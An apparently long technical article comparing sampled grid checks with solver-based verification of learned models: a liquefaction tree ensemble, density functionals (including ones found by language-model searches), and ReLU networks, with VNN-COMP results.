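| 200 | 1.6 billion | 32.6 million | 184 s | 2.513 km |

The model passed the check on every grid. Z3 then found a counterexample to the distance rule in 0.19 seconds and one to the flat-ground rule in 0.7 seconds. The model gives a 54% probability of spreading at 2.501 km from a riverbank, with a slope of 0.05%, shaking of 0.33 g and groundwater at 1.73 metres. Kumar confirmed this by running the model itself on that input.

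According to Kumar, the violation occurs only at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km and slopes below 0.05%. The grids missed it because none tested a distance in that range, though all included a slope of zero. The finest grid tested 2.496 and 2.513 km but nothing between them.

The grid missed the violation partly through bad luck. A grid with 201 values per input instead of 200, or even one with only 51 (6.8 million points in all), would have included a distance of 2.5004 km, which is inside the sliver. Either grid would have exposed the violation if one of its groundwater depths had also fallen in the sliver. A regular grid repeats the same few distances, so most of the 1.6 billion evaluations gave no new information about distance.

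### Would other samples have found it?

The distance rule applies from 2.5 to 3.29 km, and the sliver takes up 0.005 km of that, or 0.63%. It also takes up 0.48% of the range of slopes. If it covers every groundwater depth and every level of shaking below 0.35 g, it fills

0.0063 × 0.0048 ≈ 0.00003

of the region where the rule applies, or 3 parts in 100,000. Kumar does not say how far the sliver extends in those two inputs.

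The finest grid had 32.6 million points in that region. The same number of random points would land in the sliver about 980 times. Far fewer would have been enough, especially if the tester had sampled only where a rule applies:

| Region sampled | Share filled by the sliver | Random points for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input domain | 6 in 10 million | 5 million |
| Where the distance rule applies | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
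| Where the flat-ground rule applies | 0.3% | 950 |

At the speed of Kumar's finest grid, 100,000 evaluations take about a hundredth of a second, less than Z3 took. The conclusion also does not depend much on the sliver's unknown extent. If the sliver covered only 1% of the combinations of groundwater depth and weak shaking, about ten of 32.6 million random points would still fall in it. The chance of at least one hit drops below 95% only if the sliver covers less than about 0.3% of those combinations.

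A tester could also have placed a few points just inside the edge of the rule, for instance at 2.5001 km with zero slope, shaking of 0.33 g and a dozen groundwater depths. XGBoost sets its thresholds during training without using the rule's 2.5 km limit, so the two may not match. If the score drops below zero only at 2.505 km, the model breaks the rule in the strip between 2.5 and 2.505 km, and such a strip touches the edge of the rule however thin it is.

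The case is therefore stronger evidence against regular grids than against sampling in general. These estimates rely on hindsight, though, because they use the size of a violation the solver had already found. A tester who sampled 100,000 points without finding a violation could only have concluded that violations fill less than about 3 parts in 100,000 of the region. Z3 found the violation without a prior guess at its location or width.

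#### Where sampling was enough

Sampling easily found violations of the shaking rule in the unconstrained models. Kumar looked for drops in the score along 120 profiles, each of which keeps a site's other three inputs fixed while the shaking increases. The unconstrained XGBoost models had a drop in all 120 profiles and the unconstrained boosting machines in 116. The models forced to be monotone in shaking had none.

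For those models, the sampled result agrees with the proofs. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 120 sampled profiles is still consistent with violations in up to 2.5% of all profiles. The tree-by-tree proof for XGBoost rules out violations across the whole input domain, and it runs in under a second.

The solver was not always faster. It took 22 minutes to check the distance rule on the unconstrained boosting machine, about seven times as long as the finest grid search took on XGBoost. The boosting machine's violations may be easier to find by sampling, since one of its counterexamples is at 2.72 km, well away from the rule's edge. Kumar does not report a grid search on the boosting machine.

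#### What a single counterexample leaves out

A solver stops at the first solution it finds, so the counterexample need not be typical or especially bad. For the groundwater rule, Z3 returned a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres and a score of 0.065, which looks like a marginal failure. But the same model gives a site at 5.65 metres a score of 2.31, or a 91% probability of spreading. Kumar also tried seven limits for the rule, from 3 to 6 metres, and the model failed at all of them. An engineer who saw only the original counterexample might have blamed the exact choice of 5 metres.

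Explanations of individual predictions would not have revealed this failure. Kumar applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, to the site at 5.65 metres. Distance to the riverbank contributed +1.67 to the score and groundwater −0.12, the smallest of the four. An engineer would probably accept the prediction for a site near a riverbank with strong shaking and a steep slope. Testing the rule at that site exposes the problem in one evaluation, if somebody thinks to test there.

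### Formulas for the energy of electrons

The comparison that favours the grid comes from density functional theory, which chemists and physicists use to calculate the energy of molecules and solids. The calculation starts from the electron density, the number of electrons per unit volume at each point. One part of the energy, the exchange-correlation energy, has no known exact formula that can be used in practice, so researchers use an approximation called a density functional. They have proved several properties of the exact functional, called exact conditions, and can check whether an approximation has them too. One condition is that the correlation energy is never positive.

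These functionals are only partly learned models. Researchers designed some mainly to satisfy exact conditions, fitted the constants of others to data on molecules, and produced a few with machine learning. All are explicit formulas, like the results of symbolic regression but often much longer, so the comparison is more relevant to checking learned formulas than to checking trees or neural networks.

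#### The grid

In *The difference between molecules and materials*, Pederson and Burke (2023) checked hundreds of functionals on regular grids of input values. The inputs describe the electrons at one point in space. One input, r_s, is the radius of a sphere that would contain one electron on average, so it is large where electrons are sparse. Another, s, measures how steeply the density changes. A third measures the imbalance between the two directions of electron spin. The most complex functionals have at least one more input.

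The grids had 1 million points for the simplest functionals, 500 million for those with three inputs and 1 billion for those with four. Pederson and Burke chose this method because they think formulas this complicated are often impossible to check algebraically. If they find no violation on the grid, they assume the functional satisfies the condition.

Several of the conditions involve derivatives, which Pederson and Burke estimated from differences between nearby values. To allow for errors in these estimates, they ignored violations smaller than a tolerance of at most 0.001. They warn that the actual errors could exceed this tolerance, so the grid search may report some false violations as well as miss real ones that are shallow.

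#### The solver

Helal and colleagues checked the same conditions with their dReal-based tool, XCVerifier. They took five functionals and seven conditions. Some conditions do not apply to every functional, which left 31 pairs:

| Functional | Type | Proved | Counterexample found | Partly proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWN RPA | depends only on the density | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AM05 | designed from exact conditions | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
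| PBE | designed from exact conditions | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| LYP | tailored to molecules | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAN | designed from exact conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 7 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

"Partly proved" means that the solver proved the condition on part of the domain and reached no decision on the rest.

On Pederson and Burke's grids, 6 of the 31 pairs had violations. XCVerifier found counterexamples for only the same six pairs, in similar parts of the domain. Of the other 25, it proved seven completely and seven in part, and reached no decision on 11.

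### How much the agreement shows

The six confirmed violations were easy to find because each covers between 0.3% and 58% of the grid points, by Pederson and Burke's count. About 1,000 random points would have a 95% chance of hitting even the smallest. Kumar's sliver, by comparison, fills 0.00006% of its domain, so none of these six cases tests whether a grid can find a narrow violation.

The seven full proofs are better evidence, because the solver would have exposed even a narrow violation. But seven is a small sample. If one in five clean grid results were wrong, seven randomly chosen ones would still all be correct about 21% of the time. These seven were not chosen at random either, since four of them are for VWN RPA, the simplest of the five functionals. Błądek and Krawiec likewise found that sampled and formal checks gave similar results on short arithmetic formulas. The rate at which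 a grid misses violations in long formulas is harder to determine, because the solver tends to run out of time on them.

The methods also checked different inputs for PBE, LYP and AM05. XCVerifier's queries have two inputs, r_s and s, while the grid also varied the spin imbalance. A proof covers every value of r_s and s in its domain, but apparently not the spin-polarised densities that Pederson and Burke sampled.

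The reported size of the violations sometimes differs between the two methods. For one condition on PBE, Helal and colleagues describe a large region of counterexamples, but violations appear at only 0.5% of the grid points. The grid's tolerance may have hidden shallow violations, and XCVerifier marks a whole box as soon as it finds one counterexample there. For the rule that LYP's correlation energy is never positive, the violations start at s = 1.74 in the grid search and at 1.66 in XCVerifier's results. That gap is about the width of XCVerifier's smallest boxes.

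#### Rare violations that a grid did find

Pederson and Burke's tables also contain violations about as rare as Kumar's sliver. The functional mPWLYP1W breaks one condition at about 200 of the 500 million grid points, or 4 in 10 million. PW91 has a positive correlation energy at about 1,500 points.

The mPWLYP1W result depends on an estimated derivative, so it could be a numerical error. The PW91 result is more credible because it needs no derivative. These grids had 10,000 values of r_s, compared with Kumar's 200 per input, so they could catch strips that are much thinner along r_s. A grid's chance of finding a violation depends on how thick the violation is along each input and how finely the grid divides that input, so the share of the domain that the violation fills predicts that chance poorly.

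CASE21 is a machine-learned functional that its developers designed to obey many exact conditions. It satisfied six conditions at every grid point and violated a seventh at 26% of the points. The seventh is only conjectured to hold for the exact functional, so violating it may not be an error.

#### Where the solver stopped

In several of the partly proved pairs, the solver failed only in a thin strip where r_s is smallest. Helal and colleagues proved that PBE satisfies the Lieb–Oxford bound, which limits how negative the energy can be, wherever r_s is above 0.078. The remaining strip is 1.6% of the domain, and Pederson and Burke's grid has about 156 values of r_s inside it. Someone who needs assurance that PBE satisfies this bound can rely on dense sampling in the strip and on the proof everywhere else.

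dReal timed out on all seven conditions for SCAN, the most complex of the five formulas. It failed even on the simple condition about the sign of the correlation energy, after Helal and colleagues had made the domain 32 times smaller. More time did not help. The only evidence about SCAN comes from the grid search, which found no violations on a grid of 1 billion points.

That evidence is still useful. One version of SCAN modified to make calculations more stable, rSCAN, breaks three of the conditions on Pederson and Burke's grid, at 0.8%, 10% and 16% of the points. Its successor, r2SCAN, breaks none of the conditions on that grid. A grid search is good at detecting when a change to a formula causes violations this widespread, including in formulas that the solver cannot handle.

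#### When a real violation may not matter

The grid search and the solver both show that LYP breaks the rule that correlation energy must not be positive. Both check the rule point by point, which is stricter than necessary because the exact condition concerns the total correlation energy of a whole molecule or solid, where negative values elsewhere may offset a positive value at one point.

Pederson and Burke tested whether the total could be positive by constructing an artificial two-electron density in which s is large almost everywhere. LYP gives it a correlation energy of +85 thousandths of a hartree, the unit of energy in quantum chemistry, while PBE gives −21, so LYP breaks the exact condition as well.

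Real atoms and molecules have such large values of s mainly in their thin outer regions, which contribute little energy. Pederson and Burke conjecture that LYP never gives a positive total for a realistic density, and chemists have used it successfully in over 100,000 applications. The counterexamples are correct, but the input domain includes densities that hardly matter in chemistry. Choosing a more relevant domain would help chemists more here than improving the checking method.

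### Functionals found by language models

In 2026, two groups used language models to search for new functionals, which is symbolic regression with exact conditions as constraints. Both groups relied on sampled checks and did not use a solver.

Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, started from a leading functional and let a language model propose changes to its formula. After fitting the constants to chemical data, they ran four checks on each candidate:

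- Swapping the two spin directions must not change the energy. They tested this at points around one oxygen molecule.
- In a gas of uniform density, one factor in the formula must equal 0.85. They tested four densities and allowed an error of 0.5%.
- That factor must stay the same when the molecule is uniformly stretched or compressed. They tested three scales on a water molecule.
- Calculated energies must hardly change when the computer uses a finer set of points in space.

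Each failed check reduced a candidate's score by 10%. In one search without these penalties, every top-scoring functional failed at least three of the four checks, and most failed all of them. The best functional from the searches with penalties reduced the error by 9% and passed the three physical checks. Another reduced it by 6% and passed all four.

A few test points are enough to check some of these constraints. If a formula built from powers and exponentials, with no if-then-else branches, changes at all when the spins are swapped, it changes at almost every input, so nearly any test point will show the change unless it is smaller than the tolerance. A formula can violate an inequality in only a small part of the domain, however, as the pole formula shows.

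The uniform-gas rule is even easier to check. The factor depends only on quantities that have fixed values in a uniform gas, so one evaluation is enough. The functional that passed all four checks breaks this rule slightly, because it contains an extra term that does not vanish in a uniform gas. It passed because the error is below the 0.5% tolerance, and a proof that used the same tolerance would have accepted it too.

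Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, used a language model to choose corrections to r2SCAN. Each candidate had to satisfy the same 16 exact conditions as r2SCAN. The way the corrections are built guarantees four of these, and the search tested the other 12 numerically on artificial densities.

They report that only 0.6% of the language model's proposals failed these checks during optimisation, compared with 24.6% in a random search. This comparison favours the language model because a second model, acting as a critic, had already seen the first test results and rejected 330 of the 1,738 proposals. Including those rejections, 19.5% of the proposals dropped out, although the critic may have rejected some for other reasons.

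#### A proof that needs no solver

One of the sampled conditions is easy to prove for the best functional from this search, r2SCAN+. Let c be r2SCAN's correlation energy at some point, and suppose that it is not positive. The new correlation energy is

c + r × |c| × g(α) × P(α)

Here r is between 0 and 1, and α ≥ 0 describes the local arrangement of the electrons. The other two factors are

g(α) = α/(α + 0.6) × (α − 1)/(1 + ((α − 1)/1.8)²)

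P(α) = 0.237 exp(−a) + 0.391 exp(−a²) + 0.498 exp(−a³), with a = α/(1 + α)

The new energy could be positive only if the correction were larger than |c|.

1. If α is at most 1, g is zero or negative and P is positive. The correction therefore cannot raise the energy.
2. If α is above 1, the first fraction in g is below 1 and the second is at most 0.9, which it reaches at α = 2.8. Also, a is above 0.5, which keeps P below 0.89. The correction is therefore less than 0.9 × 0.89 × |c|, or about 0.8|c|.

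So r2SCAN+ has no positive correlation energy at any point where r2SCAN has none. The argument works because it doesn't depend on r2SCAN's formula, which is related to the SCAN formula that dReal could not handle. For r2SCAN itself, the evidence is still a grid search of 1 billion points that found no violations.

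## How is a neural network verified over a region of inputs?

A neural network is also an explicit formula, usually one much longer than SCAN, which was already too long for dReal. If its units are ReLUs, however, the formula consists entirely of linear pieces, and specialised programs exploit this to verify networks with millions of weights. A network with two units is enough to show how they work:

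f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5 × ReLU(x − 0.6)

The input x runs from 0 to 1, and the constraint is f(x) ≤ 0.7.

### Linear pieces

The first unit receives x, which is never negative here, so it outputs x. The second unit receives x − 0.6. When x is at most 0.6, the second unit outputs zero and f(x) = x. When x is above 0.6, it outputs x − 0.6 and f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x. The network's output therefore rises to 0.6 at x = 0.6, then falls to 0.4 at x = 1, so the constraint holds.

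A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is linear. A standard algorithm can then find its maximum over the inputs that turn on exactly those units.

Verification is difficult because the number of patterns can be very large. The first unit is always on, so it adds no cases. The second can be on or off, which makes two. Every further unit whose sign can vary doubles the count, so 300 such units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these never occur. For example, a unit that receives x − 0.8 cannot be on while one that receives x − 0.6 is off. But a verifier has to compute which patterns are impossible.

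### Why no known method is always fast

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of statements of the form "a or b or c", in which each letter may also be negated, and asks for a choice of true and false that satisfies every statement. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit is enough for each statement:

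1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one letter is true and 0 if none is. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. The sum over n statements reaches n only if every statement is true. A verifier that can decide whether the output reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle, and no known method solves every such puzzle quickly.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude these. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this fails to exclude 0.5. The theorem still holds, because requiring a − ReLU(2a − 1) to be zero excludes every value strictly between 0 and 1.

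NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest that included 100 networks made from such puzzles, which had up to 100 letters each. Four verifiers each solved all 100 networks.

### Reluplex

Before 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. The alternative was to write every ReLU as an if-then-else term and give the formula to an SMT solver, but the solver could end up trying an enormous number of on/off patterns. Reluplex, the SMT method of Katz and colleagues, delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as it can.

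It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and repairs those that are out of range, one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and the output of each ReLU as two separate variables, which may temporarily disagree. It works as follows:

1. Start with values that satisfy the network's linear equations, ignoring the permitted ranges.
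2. If a variable is out of range, move it back and adjust others to keep the equations true. If no adjustment can achieve this, the current case has no solution.
3. If all variables are in range but some ReLU's output does not match its input, change one of the two.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
5. Stop when all the values agree, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has turned out to have no solution, which gives a proof.

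Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two units, so Reluplex also raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises both the input and x to 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. The search ends with x = 0.5, without splitting either unit.

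Reluplex also keeps calculating bounds on each unit's input. If these show that the input cannot be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

### Aircraft that must not collide

The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. One version of the system used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, but 45 neural networks taking up less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Developers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations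 can rule out a bad advisory for the inputs between those tested.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

They then checked ten properties of the system. The first is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of about four and a half days, and timed out on the other four.

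These networks are now a routine benchmark. The 2026 competition had 186 ACAS Xu instances (an instance is one network with one property and a time limit) and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The table compares Reluplex with Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, on the six properties that apply to a single network. (It matches the properties to the 2026 instances by their order in the competition's list.)

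| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right turn | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 5.9 s |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | proved in 50 hours | proved in 8.4 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out | counterexample in 1.5 s |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | counterexample in 11 hours | counterexample in 1.3 s |
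| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left turn | proved in 28 hours | proved in 4.8 s |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left: clear of conflict | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 4.6 s |

Some of the speed-up comes from running Vibecheck on a graphics processor (GPU). Most leading verifiers also use different mathematics from Reluplex.

### One yes-or-no variable per unit

Mixed-integer programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression when some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly with one variable b, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In the small example, the second unit's input z = x − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and 0.4. Its output y has to satisfy four inequalities:

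y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.4b, y ≤ z + 0.6(1 − b)

If b = 1, the second and fourth together force y = z. If b = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The solver maximises x − 1.5y under these conditions, and the constraint holds if the maximum is at most 0.7.

The solver first lets b take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. This cannot lower the maximum, so the new maximum is a valid upper bound. Here it is 0.6, which proves the constraint at once. In a larger network the bound is often too high to prove the constraint, and the solver then has to fix the b values one at a time, again trying both on and off for each.

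The numbers 0.4 and 0.6 are the ends of the range of z, and a tighter range permits fewer wrong outputs when b is fractional. At z = 0, the unit's true output is 0, but with a fractional b the inequalities above permit outputs up to 0.24. If the range is unknown and 1,000 replaces both numbers, that limit rises to 500. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant in this way when they tried the commercial solver Gurobi on their eight queries. Gurobi answered three within about a second each, but timed out on the five that required it to split cases.

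### Bounds from straight lines

Bound propagation avoids the whole-number variables and calculates guaranteed limits on the output directly. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. The first unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.4], so f(x) is at most 1 − 1.5 × 0 = 1. This bound is too weak to prove f(x) ≤ 0.7 because it combines the first unit's output at x = 1 with the second unit's output for x below 0.6, and no single input produces both.

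A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line in x, which preserves the connection between the two units. The second unit's output enters f with a minus sign, so an upper bound on f needs a lower bound on that output. For any slope a from 0 to 1,

ReLU(x − 0.6) ≥ a(x − 0.6)

If x − 0.6 is positive, the right-hand side is only a fraction of it. If x − 0.6 is negative, the right-hand side is at most zero. It follows that

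f(x) ≤ x − 1.5a(x − 0.6) = (1 − 1.5a)x + 0.9a

The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum is at x = 0 or x = 1. How good the bound is depends on a:

| Slope a | Upper bound on f | Proves f(x) ≤ 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1/3 | 0.8 | no |
| 1/2 | 0.7 | yes |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | no |

At a = 2/3, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.6, the exact maximum, while the two obvious choices, a = 0 and a = 1, both fail.

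In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with a line, which leaves a linear expression in the units of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. To maximize the final expression over a box of inputs, it sets each input with a positive coefficient to its highest value and each with a negative coefficient to its lowest. If an expression adds a unit's output instead of subtracting it, the line that replaces the unit must lie above the ReLU. For z between −0.6 and 0.4, this line is 0.4(z + 0.6), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range.

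Each ReLU whose input can change sign has its own slope a, and a verifier can adjust all the slopes together by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without invalidating the proof. This technique is called α-CROWN, where α stands for the slopes.

### Splitting when the bound is too weak

Optimised lines are not always enough, because the error from each unit carries over into later layers. The verifier then uses branch and bound, as in the interval methods for formulas, but it can split on the sign of a unit as well as on an input. Splitting on the second unit settles the example exactly:

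- **Unit off.** Here x ≤ 0.6 and f(x) = x, so f(x) is at most 0.6.
- **Unit on.** Here x ≥ 0.6 and f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x, so f(x) is again at most 0.6.

With a single input, "the unit is off" means x ≤ 0.6. Deep inside a network, the same condition describes a complicated region, and a bound calculated over the original box would not account for the condition. In the first case, such a bound would be 1, reached at x = 1, which is outside that case.

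The technique β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound. When the unit is off, 0.6 − x is not negative, so adding a positive multiple of it can only raise the right-hand side:

f(x) ≤ x + β(0.6 − x)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.6 for every x in the box. In the second case, the verifier adds β(x − 0.6) to 0.9 − 0.5x, and setting β = 0.5 again gives 0.6. Gradient steps can find these multipliers too.

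If the bound still violates the constraint, this may be a false alarm caused by the lines. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and the constraint that the output must be at least −2.5. Before any splitting, the bound is 2.1 below this limit, but the suggested counterexample actually satisfies the constraint. The verifier splits on one unit and gets a false alarm in both halves, so it splits each half again. Of the four resulting cases, it proves the constraint in two, gets another false alarm in the third, and finds a real counterexample in the last, which ends the search.

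If a counterexample exists, a verifier can find it sooner by visiting the cases in a good order. Zhang and colleagues visited the case with the worst bound first, which made verification up to 80 times faster on networks that classify small images. If the constraint holds, the order helps much less, because a proof has to cover every case.

For ReLU networks, splitting is complete in theory, meaning it always reaches an answer eventually. Once the sign of every unit is known, the network is linear and a linear solver can solve that case exactly.

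### Why bounds overtook general SMT solving

A single bound calculation covers every on/off pattern of the units. With a = 2/3, the bound of 0.6 in the example applies whether the second unit is on or off, so no split is needed. An SMT solver given the ReLU as an if-then-else term has to consider both branches. In a larger network, a good bound on one case can settle every pattern of the units still undecided.

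Bound propagation also suits modern hardware. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a GPU can process many cases together. Simplex makes a long sequence of small changes, each of which depends on the one before. General SMT solvers also tend to use exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues estimate to be at least ten times slower than ordinary floating-point numbers. (They used floating-point numbers in Reluplex for that reason, and acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee of soundness.)

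Some verifiers still use ideas from SMT solving. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, records conflicts between on and off choices as an SMT solver does, but uses bounds to detect them. Leading verifiers also use mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with ranges that bound propagation has tightened.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP runs all entries on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, the competition had 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total.

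The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised lines, branch and bound and the β multipliers. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the α,β-CROWN team had already won four years in a row by 2024. Vibecheck is a newcomer, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

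α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, by a proof or a counterexample. Its results on seven benchmarks show how little the size of a network alone determines the difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Instances | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 1.5 minutes | 12 | 12 |
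| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 69 | 68 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 |

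The largest network, VGG16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its instances. In some of them, only one pixel of the image changes. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, by contrast, exclude instances that a simple bound could prove.

All but three of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsettled concern networks that recognise objects in images. One benchmark includes instances chosen because α,β-CROWN had earlier failed on them after 1,000 seconds, and this time it settled 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign networks whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, but no verifier proved any instance in this benchmark. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances. The organisers count such a claim as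 correct unless another entry finds a counterexample, so it is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

#### Searching against proving

In the competition, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, outperformed the deliberately basic entry SuperSimple mainly by proving more constraints. SuperSimple first looks for a violation by gradient descent, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

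That holds for ordinary violations, but one benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately hid from gradient descent. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

SobolBox tests evenly spread sample points, then searches for counterexamples from the most promising ones. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples. When its search finds nothing, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer calls high-confidence but not sound. None of these reports was wrong on ACAS Xu. On networks that generate images, it found 10 of 12 counterexamples and gave a wrong answer on the other two.

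#### Current tools

The α,β-CROWN team maintains a main version for general use, separate from its competition entry. Engineers can run α,β-CROWN from MATLAB R2026a or later, as MathWorks shows in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

Several of the researchers behind Reluplex introduced its successor, Marabou, in 2019, and version 2.0 followed in 2024. Zhang and colleagues list Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the tools that use branch and bound. Marabou was not in the 2026 competition, so the results can't be used to compare it directly with the current leaders.

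### Smooth units and slopes

Many networks use smooth units such as tanh or the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Lines can bound these units too, but the units have no on or off state to split on, so the verifier splits the range of a unit's input and fits tighter lines to each part. The error shrinks with every split but may not reach zero, so a constraint that the network only just satisfies may remain undecided, as with interval methods for sine.

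*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025) extends α,β-CROWN in this way. The extended verifier covers the sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), as well as products of units, which occur in transformers. It chooses where to split using a table of good splitting points prepared in advance. Other verifiers support fewer functions. PyRAT handles ReLU, sigmoid and softmax, among others, while Bright and nnenum focus on ReLU networks.

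Checking monotonicity requires either two copies of the network or its derivative. Until recently, the competition's file format allowed only one copy. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several, and one new benchmark uses this to check ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity. The property was false in all 50 of the benchmark's instances, and four verifiers found all 50 counterexamples.

The slope of a ReLU network depends only on which units are on. In the small example, the slope is 1 when the second unit is off and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it is on, so f is not monotone. Unlike a tree ensemble, a ReLU network has no jumps, so it is increasing if its slope is never negative wherever the slope exists.

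The competition's benchmarks state conditions on inputs and outputs, not on derivatives. To check a condition on a derivative, a user can make the derivative part of the network to be verified. The power grid benchmark similarly adds layers to the end of its networks, which use sines and cosines to calculate how much a prediction violates the physical constraints. α,β-CROWN accepts general computations like these. The derivative of a tanh unit is 1 − tanh², which adds a product to the calculation and loosens the bounds.

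### Small regions and whole domains

Much verification research concerns local robustness, which means that a small change to a given input must not change the network's decision. The region is then a tiny box around one data point. A domain constraint must hold over the whole input domain, which is usually much harder to prove for the same network.

In a small box, the inputs to most units cannot change sign. For x between 0.2 and 0.3, the second unit of the example receives an input between −0.4 and −0.3, so it is off. No unit is left to split, and plain interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum of 0.3.

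A smaller box also makes the lines more accurate for the units that can still change sign. At z = 0, the upper line lies 0.24 above the ReLU when z runs from −0.6 to 0.4, but only 0.024 above it when z runs from −0.06 to 0.04. A box a tenth as wide therefore reduces this error to a tenth, and smaller errors in one layer lead to narrower ranges in the next.

Katz and colleagues measured the effect on an ACAS Xu network. They took a fixed input and proved that the advisory stays the same as long as no input value changes by more than δ:

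| δ | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours |

A network ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long to verify. Attempts to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network and covering the whole domain, succeeded only on small networks. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, covers every angle and nearly the full range of distances and speeds.

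The same contrast appears in the 2026 results. Each of the 12 safety certificates must hold over a controller's entire range of states. Six do, but SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none of them. On a benchmark of image classifiers with over 500,000 parameters each, it proved 21 of the 25 instances that the best verifiers could prove. Those instances cover small regions around single images, and most of the networks had been trained in a way that makes them easier to verify.

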